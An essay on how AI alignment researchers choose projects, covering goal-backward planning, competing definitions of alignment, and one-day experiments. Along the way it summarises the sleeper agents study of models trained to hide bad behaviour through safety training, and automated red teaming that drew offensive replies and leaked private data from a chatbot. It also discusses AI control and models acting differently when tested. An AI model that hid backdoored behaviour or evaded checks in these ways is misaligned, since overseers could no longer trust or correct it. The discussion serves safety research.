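They first chose tasks that already had a reward and hid it from the system, so that they could check the results. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the system learned a good deal on most of them but never got past the first level of Q*bert. The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

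Then they tried behaviour that had no existing reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. For the Atari games, the researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Reducing the human time further would therefore save little, and anyone continuing the work could address another requirement.

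The sleeper agents study of 2024 needed more thought at an earlier stage, because the Anthropic researchers had to decide which flaw to demonstrate in a model before they could run an experiment. They trained language models to hide bad behaviour and tested whether standard safety training would remove it. Perez, who worked on the study, counts it as back-chaining. It belongs to a line of work on "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a particular flaw so that researchers can study it.

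Perez says no quick experiment could answer that question, because the uncertainty was about what would be scientifically interesting or what would influence policy. His colleague Evan Hubinger spent about a week thinking about which model organisms the team should build, which is partly how they arrived at sleeper agents. A week was not long to spend choosing a line of work that took up much of Perez's time over six to twelve months. To find out what would influence policy, Perez suggests talking to people in close touch with policymakers.

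### How long chains fail

Working backward produces a chain of claims, and the project helps only if all of them hold. For the student, the chain might be:

1. Future models will detect tests.
2. Detecting a test will change how they behave.
3. They will represent this knowledge in roughly the way that current models do.
4. The student can find a method that suppresses it without changing much else.
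5. Developers will use the method before deciding whether to release a model.

Each of these claims sounds reasonable. Suppose each has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the whole plan is more likely to fail than to succeed.

| Chance that each step holds | 3 steps | 5 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 17% | 6% |
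| 80% | 51% | 33% | 17% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 43% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 66% |

A five-step plan has an 80% chance of success only if each step has about a 96% chance. This calculation can underestimate a plan's chances. Someone who splits one claim into three easy ones should give each a higher probability, or the plan will look worse just because its description is longer. There may also be more than one way to complete a step. If every step had two independent routes, each with an 80% chance of working, the five-step plan would succeed about 82% of the time. A failed plan can also produce something useful, as the rope project did with trajectory optimisation.

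The order of testing also matters. Suppose a project depends on two steps. One takes ten days to test and has a 90% chance of working, and the other takes two days and has a 60% chance. Starting with the slow test takes 11.8 days on average, because the researcher will usually need to run the quick one too. Starting with the quick test takes 8 days on average, because there is a 40% chance it will show that its step doesn't work, which makes the slow test unnecessary.

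### Signs of a broken link

In *Managing risks in research*, Reid describes keeping a list of around 50 risks for one project, ranked by how much damage each could do and how uncertain it is. Reid starts with rough categories because nobody can rank risks accurately at the beginning. The list needs regular revision, since a risk that looked small in the first month may turn out to be the most serious.

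Being unable to produce even a toy example is an early warning sign. *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)* says that new researchers often go for long periods without testing their ideas, and recommends including at least a toy example when explaining an idea to people outside the project. If the student cannot construct one pair of prompts where detecting a test changes the model's answer, a better method of suppressing detection will have no effect to remove.

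Researchers can sometimes find which part of a project is failing by replacing one part with a perfect substitute. Christiano and colleagues replaced human judges with a program that compared clips using the true reward and so never made a human's mistakes. On Breakout and Space Invaders, the system still did worse than one trained directly on the reward, so more careful human judges could not have closed that gap by themselves.

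A score can also rise while the behaviour gets no closer to the goal. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training, the reward predictor captured only part of what mattered. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so the rallies went on indefinitely. Anyone watching the game could see the problem. Collecting comparisons throughout training worked better because they covered what the system had since learned to do.

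Whether the project would advance the goal is harder to test by experiment. Perez writes a two-page description of the problem, the proposed solution and the planned experiments, then sends it to people whose judgement he respects. He says the most useful criticism at that stage is often that the project would not matter much even if it succeeded completely, an objection that progress on the experiments cannot answer.

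Perez also worries when a project needs a month of preparation before its first experiment, since the researcher learns nothing about the chain until then. But he thinks RLHF may have been worth that much preparation, so a long setup is a reason to look for a quicker test rather than to give up. He also describes projects that fail more slowly, making some progress but never producing a result that clearly shows the approach is working.

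When a step between the project and the goal fails, the researcher can often keep the goal and try another approach. For example, Schulman gave up on Q-learning for locomotion but still wanted the robot to run.

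## Choosing a goal when alignment researchers disagree about it

"Make AI safe" is a much harder goal to keep fixed than "make a robot run," because people could call very different outcomes safe. A company could build a powerful system that obeys its operators, including one who wants to be a dictator. It could build the system but restrict it to mathematics on a sealed computer, or it could decide not to build it. A researcher who worked backward from each of these outcomes would arrive at three unrelated projects.

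The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, separates such cases using two aims, which he calls Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended and end up as the dominant actors on the planet. Benefits means that some people are able to use the main good things superintelligent AI could offer, such as cures for diseases. By "superintelligent" he means vastly better than any human expert at almost every mental task. Losing Safety counts as failure, but there are several ways not to fail:

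- People avoid the problem if they never build superintelligent agents.
- They handle it if they build such agents and keep control, but cannot safely get them to use their main abilities.
- They solve it if they build the agents, keep control, and can safely put those abilities to work.

A researcher who hopes to avoid the alignment problem might study whether narrower AI could supply most of the benefits of superintelligent agents. One who hopes to handle the problem might work on containment, and one who hopes to solve it has to ask what would motivate an agent to help. Carlsmith concentrates on solving it because he thinks people may well build superintelligent agents quite soon. He still wants to keep the other options open, including giving up some of the benefits.

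Solving the problem in Carlsmith's sense would also leave some risks in place. One company could solve it while somebody else's rogue AI was already loose. His definition doesn't require safety that lasts forever, or methods that work on the most powerful AI anyone could ever build. He argues that people who had solved his version could ask their superintelligent systems for help with the rest.

Researchers also use the word "alignment" for aims that can conflict. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes reliability at a task, good effects on society, and avoiding an AI takeover. Its example of a conflict is work on reducing hallucination, a language model's tendency to make things up. Less hallucination makes a model more reliable and may reduce misinformation. But unless the work comes with specific countermeasures, a researcher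 worried about takeover may object to it because it makes the model more competent. So a student who writes only "this project improves alignment" in a proposal leaves unclear whether the project would make a takeover less likely or slightly more likely.

### Five end goals and who holds them

Paul Christiano's goal is intent alignment. In 2018 he defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. An assistant that books the wrong train because it misread the timetable is still aligned in this sense. The definition leads to a fairly specific research problem, which is how to distinguish an AI that is trying from one that is pretending. The definition doesn't require the operator to want something good. Similarly, Carlsmith doesn't count an AI as rogue if a doomsday cult builds it to destroy the world and it obeys.

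Giving the AI good values would make the outcome depend less on the operator. In the strictest version, which Carlsmith calls complete alignment, the AI shares the values that people would endorse after unlimited reflection. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" is the best-known example. The argument for complete alignment is that nobody will be able to restrain, correct or switch off a superintelligent agent with long-term goals, so even a small error in its values would eventually ruin the future. Carlsmith doubts most of this argument. He thinks people can probably limit what such an agent can do and give it firm rules, such as not lying, and that they shouldn't give up on being able to correct it.

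Working backward from good values is also difficult because somebody has to decide which values are good. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 alignment papers, finds that researchers have written a great deal about aligning AI with human values but paid too little attention to what those values are and whose should count.

Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, thinks partial measures can reduce the risk substantially. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental tasks.) One is to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Another is AI control, which tries to get useful work from a model while preventing it from doing serious damage even if it tries to. Reducing risk this way suits a researcher who works backward from a goal, because they can look for each measure's failures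 now.

Others want an AI safe enough to take over alignment research. Carlsmith mainly wants safe, superintelligent help with the arrival of advanced AI, and he sees a case for aiming first at systems closer to human level that could already improve the situation radically. Jan Leike, at Anthropic, has for years advocated automating alignment research. AI agents can already do some of this work where benchmarks exist, but whether people could trust them without benchmarks is a harder question.

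Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, wants a fundamental science of intelligence, including agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals and to make decisions. Early researchers in agent foundations, many of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not expect to apply it to language models. Ngo hopes it can help align neural networks that companies build without understanding how intelligence works. In *What just happened?*, his 2026 history of the field, he objects to automating alignment research because an AI that is better at alignment research will also be better at making AI more capable.

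These goals overlap. An AI that people can trust with alignment research presumably has to be trying to do what they want, so progress on intent alignment would help with both. The choice between them matters more for projects that serve only one, such as a theorem about ideal agents that would take ten years to apply.

### What researchers agree on

Ranking areas of work by researchers' average ratings doesn't settle which end goal to choose, because how important an area is depends on the goal. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked researchers in industry, universities and civil society to rate 105 areas of technical work, but not end goals, for importance and tractability. It then ranked the areas by multiplying the two ratings, which is close to the calculation that Hamming's conditions suggest. If half the respondents give an area 9 because it serves their goal and the other half give it 1, it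 averages 5, the same as an area that everyone considers middling, even though it could be an excellent choice for the people whose goal it serves.

Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because learning about safety makes people more worried, or because worried people are more likely to learn about it. Even people who agree that the risk is 20% can want to reduce it in different ways.

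Researchers agree more about lists of research topics. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) aims to bring together points of broad consensus. Its organisers sent drafts to dozens of researchers from universities and AI companies, and to people from governments and civil society, and revised the document over several rounds. That process favours topics that people can support for different reasons. Shah and Ngo could both want interpretability on such a list, one to catch a model misbehaving and the other to learn how intelligence works, but they would probably choose different projects within it.

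### Shah and Ngo on partial measures

Shah and Ngo argued about this in the comments on a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In the post, the team explained why it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to working on more immediate safety problems. Ngo wrote that large parts of the field were "not even aspiring to be the type of thing that could solve misalignment". He later added that he mostly meant work other than the interpretability team's. Shah replied that some people do think partial measures can substantially reduce the risk, and that the great majority of progress in the world happens this way. He thought several existing lines of work could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could know in advance that they had succeeded.

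Ngo then decided that he had combined two different complaints. Some people had stopped trying to make models more aligned and were working mainly to influence politics. Others were still trying, but took an engineering approach when he wanted a scientific one. By science he meant work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that people would know about in advance if it succeeded. His example was the goal of stopping models from acting differently when tested. He thought this could be part of an engineering solution, but could also turn into collecting evidence to convince politicians and the heads of AI companies. The student with the test-detecting model should therefore decide early whether the project is meant to fix that behavior or to persuade people.

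Shah thought that dismissing engineering made most sense for someone who considered disaster very likely. He had in mind a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. If x stands for everything people have done to improve the situation, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>).

Suppose a set of partial measures adds 0.4 to x. The measures would raise a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 60%, but they would raise a 1.8% chance only to 2.7%, and people would then reasonably look for something more radical. The curve is also flat at the top. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple estimated a 5–8% chance of extinction even assuming no further progress on alignment, which implies at least a 92% chance of avoiding it. The same measures would raise a 93% chance to about 95%.

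Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%, which surprised Shah. Shah's curve implies that someone with that estimate should usually expect partial measures to help. But this assumes that the measures increase x, and Ngo doubts that people can tell whether they do. He said that agent foundations and the detailed study of networks' internal workings were roughly the only parts of AI safety that seemed reliably good to him. He did not know whether RLHF, tests of dangerous abilities or most governance work had helped, done harm or made no difference. Shah accepted that any part of the field, including science, had at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but he thought the field's overall expected effect was clearly good.

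Ngo's best evidence is the history of RLHF. In his account, alignment researchers justified it as a step toward overseeing more capable systems, and it then helped make ChatGPT pleasant to use. ChatGPT's launch brought many billions of dollars into AI. Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, thinks the launch would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained the model to imitate good conversations instead. Ngo answers that people preferred the outputs of a small RLHF-trained model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. This comparison shows that RLHF was powerful, but it doesn't measure how much smaller ChatGPT's effect would have been without it.

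Ngo also says he is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. The history he gives is a good reason to expect side effects from a partial measure, and to ask who else would use it. It gives less reason to treat the expected benefit of engineering as zero, because RLHF is one technique and an unusually successful one. Science has side effects too. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity was a main driver of AI progress, and a good theory of intelligence could help companies build more capable systems.

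### Scoring projects under several goals

A student who can't settle this dispute can still compare projects. Suppose the student takes three of the end goals seriously and has three possible projects. The training project is a new way of getting models to follow their operators' intentions. The theory project studies how goals form inside a network. The diagnosis project develops tools for finding out why a model misbehaved. The student scores how much each project would help if a given end goal turned out to be the right one. All the numbers are invented:

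| Project | Intent alignment | AI that takes over alignment research | Science of intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Theory | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Diagnosis | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The student then needs a credence for each goal, meaning the probability that it is the right one to work toward. With credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the training project's total is 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.1. The theory project gets 4.1 and the diagnosis project gets 5.8. The diagnosis project has the highest total even though it is not the best project for intent alignment or for science.

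A more confident student could get a different answer. With a credence of 80% in intent alignment and 10% in each of the other two goals, training scores 6.8, diagnosis 5.9 and theory 2.9, so training beats diagnosis, the compromise. If the student divides the remaining credence equally between the other two goals, training overtakes diagnosis once the credence in intent alignment passes about 64%. A student who is 60% sure and one who is 70% sure would probably describe their views in the same words, but they should choose different projects.

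The scores also have to be in the same units, and it is hard to say what those units are. Suppose the student decides that success at a science of intelligence would be worth four times as much as the table assumes. With the original credences, theory now scores 8.9 and diagnosis 8.8, although the student is no more confident in science as a goal than before.

Some scores could be negative, as Jha and colleagues' example of hallucination suggests. If a better training method makes dangerous systems arrive sooner, its score under science of intelligence might be −4 instead of 1. The confident student should still choose training, which would score 6.3 against 5.9 for diagnosis. Diagnosis would come out ahead only if training's score under science of intelligence fell below −8. Someone who thinks Ngo is probably wrong, but whose work would do serious harm if he is right, is in roughly this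 student's situation.

The totals aren't reliable to one decimal place, but the table can help a student find out which disagreement affects the choice. If training has the highest total under every credence the student finds plausible, the student can start without resolving the argument between Shah and Ngo. It is worth spending a few days talking to people who hold the other view if the highest-scoring option changes at 64%.

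### Committing, hedging and dividing the work

The confident student is in effect committing to one end goal, which has advantages that the scores leave out. A researcher who spends years on one goal learns what it requires and can recognise an opening that others would miss. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the Google DeepMind team's approach, argues that researchers should commit either to understanding a model or to improving a measured result. When they try to do both, it claims, the measured result takes priority, because a method that teaches people something can still score lower than a simpler one. If that is true of the diagnosis project, its scores of 6, 6 and 5 are too high.

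Researchers who commit to a goal may choose the wrong one. They also tend to work with people who share their view, so they may hear the best objections late. Ngo says he once strongly downvoted a post that questioned the field's closeness to AI companies, probably because he was scared of alienating OpenAI, and that he was horrified when he reread it. Researchers can guard against this by writing down at the start what evidence would change their goal, then showing it to someone with a different goal.

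Hedging means choosing work that is useful under several goals. Google DeepMind's team recommends hedging in exploratory projects by starting in a "robustly useful setting", which looks good from several perspectives instead of depending on one account of how the work will help. Such a setting often resembles an important aspect of future systems and is likely to contain interesting behaviour and useful proxy tasks. The team admits that the concept is fuzzy and subjective.

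One of its examples is the study of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Better ways to understand those steps could help investigators decide whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or confused. They could also help people assess behaviour that a monitoring system flagged, and clarify what it means for a model to have goals. The team thinks tiny language models and model organisms are too artificial to count as robustly useful settings, so it wants a more convincing argument for how a project on them would help.

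A setting can look good from several perspectives because they all share an assumption. Most uses of reasoning models, for example, depend on dangerous future systems resembling current language models. Suppose a project serves four end goals only if that assumption holds, and it has a 70% chance of holding. There is then a 30% chance that the project serves none of them, so counting goals makes it look less risky than it is. The Google DeepMind team accepts that people who expect very different systems would be less excited about this work, but adds that they should also be less excited about nearly all experimental safety research.

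If every student hedged by choosing the diagnosis project, nobody would do the specialised work that is best for any single goal. The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher similarly argued in 1990 that a scientific community can do better when some of its members work on an approach they all consider less promising.

Suppose ten researchers could all work on approach A, with a 50% chance of success. If four of them move to approach B, A's chance falls only to 45%, because the last few people on A were adding little, and B has a 20% chance. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.55 × 0.80 = 56%. The group therefore does better by splitting up, even if all ten correctly believe that A is more promising.

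Kitcher also argued that researchers who care about credit may spread out without anyone directing them. If ten people work on A and share the credit equally, each has the equivalent of a 5% chance of getting all of it. Someone who moves to B alone does better, with an 8% chance of success.

His argument fits alignment imperfectly. Two approaches to the same scientific question rarely damage each other, but Ngo thinks some work done in the name of alignment has made the problem harder. If B's researchers lower A's chance from 45% to 30%, the group's total chance of success falls to 1 − 0.70 × 0.80 = 44%, which is worse than leaving everyone on A. Credit may also concentrate researchers instead of spreading them out when a few companies have most of the money and prestige. Ngo says prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

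To use Kitcher's argument, the student also needs to know how many people are already working toward each goal, and researchers disagree about which kind of work has too many people. The Google DeepMind team thinks that some of the field should pursue basic science out of curiosity, but that too many researchers already do so because they enjoy it. Ngo thinks there is too little of this work. A student could count recent papers and job advertisements, but by the time a shortage is obvious, hundreds of other students may have noticed it and moved to fill it.

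Ngo suggests that researchers choose as though they were deciding for many people besides themselves. That makes "work on whatever is most neglected" a poor rule here, because everyone who follows it would choose the same goal. A rule such as "among the goals you find plausible, pick the one your skills suit best" would spread people across different goals, since their skills differ. The student who is good at building datasets and the one who likes proofs could then assign the same credences to the three end goals and still choose different projects.

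## Starting from a promising technique or result

A student who likes a technique can start before choosing an end goal. When Perez works bottom-up, he begins with a rough idea of why the work could matter and fills in the details during the project or afterwards. In 2024 he said this approach was probably underrated in alignment research, though he thinks it works less well for junior researchers without a mentor to give them direction.

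### One day of experiments

Perez's procedure is short:

1. Try the idea for about a day.
2. Write up the results, the motivation, and why the work might be relevant to alignment.
3. Send the write-up to colleagues who are likely to criticise it.
4. Continue or drop the idea, depending on their specific comments and general reaction.

Sometimes the trial takes only a couple of hours or a few messages to a model. Perez's example is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is in training or in a test. He had read a little about why people cared about it, but had never ranked it against other topics. He woke up wondering how a model would respond to a particular question, asked it, and found the result interesting enough to pursue.

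He experiments before asking for advice because people find it hard to judge such a project in the abstract. The value of tests of situational awareness, for example, depends mostly on their details. A colleague who can read 20 questions and the model's answers might notice that the model is only repeating phrases from its training data.

The student with the new sparse autoencoder could run it for a day on requests that a recent model refuses, then write a page about which components were active. If a colleague replies that a simpler method would have found the same thing, the student has lost only a day.

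A good result after one day is weak evidence that an idea is worth pursuing. Suppose a researcher tries 20 ideas, of which two are good. A trial looks promising for 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones. On average, 1.6 good ideas and 3.6 bad ones will look promising, so an idea that looks promising has only a 31% chance of being good. A second promising result on a different model, with the same error rates and independent errors, would raise that to 64%. The first result justifies a few more days of work, but probably not a year.

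The trial also doesn't test whether the topic matters. Perez says he doesn't have particularly strong intuitions about alignment and largely relies on other people's views about which areas are important. He thinks people have discussed many of these areas for a long time without turning the ideas into experiments. For a completely new direction, he would want to think harder about what problem it addresses.

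### When to stop

Perez treats an experiment that takes more than a day as a warning sign, because he can't start it in the evening and use the result the next morning. An experiment that takes more than a week worries him more. In 60 working days, a researcher can run 60 one-day experiments in sequence, using each result to design the next, but only 12 that take a working week each. Perez's other warning sign is a month of preparation before the first experiment, which would reduce the 12 to about eight.

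This style suits work that only requires sampling from an existing model. It is less suited to making image classifiers resist attacks, because researchers have already tried many of the easy ideas there, so a newcomer needs to read more. Perez once spent a month reading before choosing a project, then for a while thought most earlier work was irrelevant. He now does a little quick reading in a new area. If a day's search turns up nothing relevant, he goes back to his own experiments.

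Projects that make slow progress without a clear result are harder to stop, because another month of work would nearly always help a little. Perez compares that month with a month spent on the best alternative. He also finds it emotionally easier to switch to a more exciting project than to decide that the current one has failed.

In Schulman's experience, researchers switch projects too often more than they switch too rarely. A new idea looks attractive during a long struggle with the current one, but its first results usually disappoint, and it then needs sustained work too. He suggests looking back over several months of work. There should be many small dead ends, but most of the time should have gone to projects that produced something, such as a paper. He makes an exception for ideas that are quick to try and could have large benefits, the kind Perez's one-day trial is meant for.

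### Evaluations written in a weekend

One of Perez's projects tested whether models would say they wanted power or had other undesirable tendencies. He wrote some test questions and sent them to Surge, a company whose crowd workers wrote more. Each round took about a week, and the task was harder to explain than he had expected. He spent about 20% of his time on this while working mainly on another project, which already had some results.

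At some point he became convinced that a language model should be able to write the questions. On a Friday he told his collaborators that he would get models to do it that weekend. He already knew what good questions looked like and how slow the existing process was. He did not know whether a model could write them well enough, but he could find out by reading its output, and if the attempt failed, he would have lost a weekend.

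By the end of the weekend he had a large set of working evaluations. He then dropped his main project, and says the decision was easy because the new results were so much more promising.

The project's goal was set before that weekend and didn't change. Perez was working forward when he used a quick result to choose both the method and how to spend the following months. If he had compared the two projects on paper that Friday, he might well have chosen the main one, since it had results and the other was stuck.

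### From hard questions to red teaming

As an intern at DeepMind, Perez worked with Geoffrey Irving on a project that changed more completely. They wanted a set of hard questions whose answers they didn't know, to use in research on scalable oversight. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't check directly. One method is debate, in which AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges.

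Perez searched collections of real Google queries, but most were factual and unexciting. He tried increasingly complicated ways of filtering them and considered searching language models' training data. Then a colleague asked whether he had tried generating the questions with a language model. Right after the meeting she sent him some examples, and he thought they were great. The team changed the project's direction that week.

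When Perez made that decision, he had seen a few good questions and a lot of evidence that the old method was going badly. The main use of the idea came later. A model that could write questions for another model could also write questions that made the other model misbehave. Deliberately attacking a system to find its faults is called red teaming, and the project became *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022).

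Their method used one language model to write questions, a chatbot to answer them, and a classifier to flag offensive answers. The simplest version gave the first model the beginning of a list, headed "List of questions to ask someone", and let it continue. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The researchers typically needed only a few minutes to find a suitable prompt for a new kind of failure. They also found that the chatbot leaked private training data and gave out real hospital phone numbers as its own.

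They then used reinforcement learning to reward the first model for questions that drew offensive replies. The strongest version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", for example asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. When the researchers kept the model closer to its original behaviour, its questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human attackers.

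The introduction to the published paper starts from the need to find harmful behaviour before release, and gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into posting racist messages. This is a good reason for the work, but it is not why the project started. The result also met a different need. The original project called for questions whose answers nobody could check, but offensive replies are fairly easy to recognise, so a classifier could count them. A researcher who changes direction like this should ask whether anyone is still working on the first problem.

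### Learning from written feedback

The comparisons people make in RLHF give a model little information about what was wrong with the worse answer, while a written comment such as "you left out the price" specifies what to change. Perez spent a day or two testing whether language models could use such comments in the prompt. They seemed able to, which gave him a reason to develop a training method that used written feedback.

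Perez learned less from this trial than from the one for the evaluations, where the weekend's output was already usable. He knew that models could respond to a comment they were shown, but he didn't yet know whether training on comments would improve their later answers. He could still justify the larger project, because a failure in the trial would have been a strong sign that the method wouldn't work.

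Perez chose which projects to describe, and all of them succeeded. We don't know how many of his other one-day trials failed. The missing failures matter less for his method than they did for Hamming's advice about great problems, because a failed trial takes only a day. But without them, we can't tell how often a promising day leads to a useful project.

### Just after a new model appears

Perez thinks working forward is most useful when a clearly more capable generation of models comes out, or when models gain a new ability such as understanding images or running code. Around the time of GPT-3, few alignment researchers worked on language models, and a lot was still untried. His work on written feedback came from that period. He says that at such times a researcher can get much further in a day by trying things than by reasoning from first principles.

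A technique that failed with older models can work once newer models gain the ability it needs. An attempt to have models write evaluations, for example, could fail with one generation and succeed with the next, and a researcher who remembers the failure may be slower to try again than a newcomer. Published results also describe older models, so having read them all is less of an advantage.

Mikita Balesni, a researcher at Apollo interviewing Perez, suggested that people need to struggle with a problem before they can appreciate what a new ability is good for. Perez's own stories fit this, since he saw the value of generated text after dealing with slow crowd workers and dull search queries. Perez replied that he could have found those solutions faster. When he sees people doing a task by hand, he now tells them to try it with a language model.

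The advantage fades as people try the easy ideas. Perez also sees a reason to start from a goal even when easy ideas remain, because some safety problems need solutions before developers build more powerful models. For example, he expected that people would soon be able to do serious harm by tricking models into breaking their rules, so he wanted to work on that problem whether or not it offered the quickest results.

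### The risk of being second

Schulman's objection that people who read the same papers have similar ideas and scoop each other (publish the same result first) applies here too, because everyone with access to a new model can try the same easy experiments in the same week. He thinks breakthroughs in idea-driven research require an exceptionally deep understanding of a subject and a perspective that differs from everyone else's. He says this is difficult, though some people manage it.

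Major AI breakthroughs may attract so much attention to the winning approaches that the range of ideas available for the next discovery shrinks. A preprint by Beichen Lu and colleagues on computer-science papers published between 1990 and 2025 suggests this, according to Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026). The rush to improve DQN, which Schulman avoided, is the kind of episode they describe.

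Most of Perez's ideas did not come from papers on how to do something slightly better. To avoid duplicating work, he spends half an hour talking to any group that seems to be doing the same thing, and almost always finds that they have a different problem or angle. If the problem is exactly the same and the other group has made progress, he recommends joining them or switching projects.

Perez is often pleased when another group takes on a good idea, because he can then do something else. This makes sense for a researcher who mainly wants the work done. A doctoral student who needs a first publication may find this harder, although being scooped after a one-day trial is much better than being scooped after a year's work.

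### Would somebody else have done it?

A commenter on the interview made a more serious objection. They summarised the method as "forward-chain from what seems quick and easy" while paying attention to what others talk about, and called it a recipe for mediocre projects. The commenter argued that such projects would reliably produce publications and discussion but have almost no counterfactual impact (the difference a project makes compared with what would have happened without it), because somebody else would probably have done something similar.

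This can reverse the earlier choice between project A, which scored 2, and project B, which scored 4. Suppose there is an 80% chance that others would do B anyway, and a 10% chance that they would do A. Assume also that a project works or fails regardless of who does it. The researcher makes a difference only when nobody else would have done the work:

| Project | Original score | Chance that others would do it | Counterfactual score |
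|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10% | 1.8 |
| B | 4 | 80% | 0.8 |

A is now more than twice as good as B. B would be better only if the chance of others doing it were below 55%.

The calculation leaves out the value of finishing first. If having a result earlier is worth a quarter of its full value, B's score rises to 1.6 and A's to 1.85, so A is still slightly ahead. If it is worth more than a third, B scores higher. Someone who expects dangerous models within two years could reasonably value a one-year head start that highly.

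Perez replied that people who don't like his research shouldn't take his advice on choosing projects. He said his approach is controversial on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, but less so among people who work on language models. His main defence is that some promising research agendas get too little execution, or almost none, and that a researcher who works quickly and well could double the amount of good work on one of them. He agreed that the approach is wrong for someone who thinks the existing agendas are unpromising or already get more work than they deserve.

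So they disagree partly about whether alignment is short of ideas or of people to carry them out. Perez recommends an essay on this by the machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers, *credit assignment deep learning* (2017), which argues that an idea, its communication and its implementation contribute equally to its impact. Dettmers imagines someone who has every idea in deep learning but can't communicate them or write code. He says this person deserves no credit, because nobody can know that they deserve any. If a second person explains the ideas and another makes them work, he says all three people deserve equal credit, because each is necessary.

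Each role's third of the credit is divided among the people in it. If one person has the ideas, 1,000 people communicate them and 1,000 implement them, the person with the ideas gets 1/3 of the credit and each of the others gets 1/3,000. On this view, a student should find out which role has too few people. If dozens of researchers are discussing tests of situational awareness and nobody is running them, the student should run some.

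Dettmers also considers people who connect others. In one of his examples, the first person has all the ideas but can explain them only to a second, who can pass them on only to a third, who explains them to the world. He divides the credit among them using PageRank, a formula that ranks the members of a network by their connections. The second person gets 43%, the first 34% and the third 23%. A researcher who turns a forum discussion into an experiment that others can copy may be in a similar position to the second person, even without a new idea or much engineering skill.

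But a share of the credit is different from counterfactual impact. If one person has the ideas, another communicates them and a third implements them, removing any one person loses the whole result, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100% but gets only a third of the credit. When 1,000 people implement an idea, removing one may change nothing. Dettmers's shares rightly favor the scarcer role, but the student can't use them to estimate how likely it is that someone else will do a particular project. The essay also doesn't say which role is scarce in alignment.

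The red-teaming project shows why this is hard to judge even afterwards. Perez's colleague thought of generating questions with a language model as soon as she heard the problem, and the idea now seems obvious to Perez, so somebody else would probably have had it soon. But the earlier work the paper cites relied on people to write the test questions or supply many examples. The team also produced half a million questions, trained a classifier and compared several ways of finding failures, which took much more work than the colleague did after that meeting.

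This suggests that the commenter is right about many one-day trials, because an experiment that is easy for one researcher is usually easy for others. Perez's reply is more convincing for the months of careful work that may follow. Before starting that work, the student could ask a few people in the area whether anyone is already doing it, and who would do it if the student didn't. If nobody can name a person or a group, 80% is probably too high.

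### When AI agents choose the projects

Duplication may be worse among AI agents, because copies of one model tend to make the same judgements. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) reports an experiment in which Averroes Labs let 120 agents each choose an AI safety project. Their choices overlapped as much as if each agent had picked uniformly at random from about 60 projects. When the same agents used a weighted random draw, their choices overlapped only as much as if they had picked uniformly from about 890.

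The second figure can be larger than the number of agents because it measures crowding rather than counting projects. If agents choose at random from 60 equally likely projects, any two agents have a 1 in 60 chance of choosing the same one. There are 7,140 pairs among 120 agents, so about 119 pairs would match. With 890 projects, about eight pairs would.

For the draw, an agent divides its field into 5 to 10 options, lists a few example projects under each, and weights each option by how much promising work it contains. It picks one using a real random number generator, then divides that option and draws again until it reaches a single testable question. When agents only listed options and took their favourite, their choices were not clearly more spread out than those of agents without help, so the improvement came from the draw.

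Random choice sometimes gives an agent a project it considers worse. Averroes Labs could not measure how much value this loses, but an invented example shows when random choice is still worthwhile. Suppose two agents both value project X at 10 and project Y at 8, and a second agent on the same project adds nothing. If both take their favourite, the total value is 10. If each chooses at random, with weights of 10 for X and 8 for Y, they choose different projects about half the time, and the average total is 13.6. An agent working alone would average 9.1 by choosing at random, compared with 10 by taking its favourite.

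Averroes Labs also tested whether agents would follow this advice if they found it online. It ran about 5,300 agents on six Claude and GPT models and placed a link to a letter about the method in their search results. Across about 50 versions, the title made the most difference. Of the GPT-6 Astra agents, 4 of 20 used the method when the title was an instruction to draw their project at random, compared with 15 of 16 when the title was an offer of advice on picking a good project while many agents are choosing at once.

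Agents that searched for general research advice often skipped the letter and read classics such as Hamming instead. OpenAI agents reviewing the literature never opened the letter in 221 attempts. These results show how to get agents to use the draw, but not that the agents then did better research.

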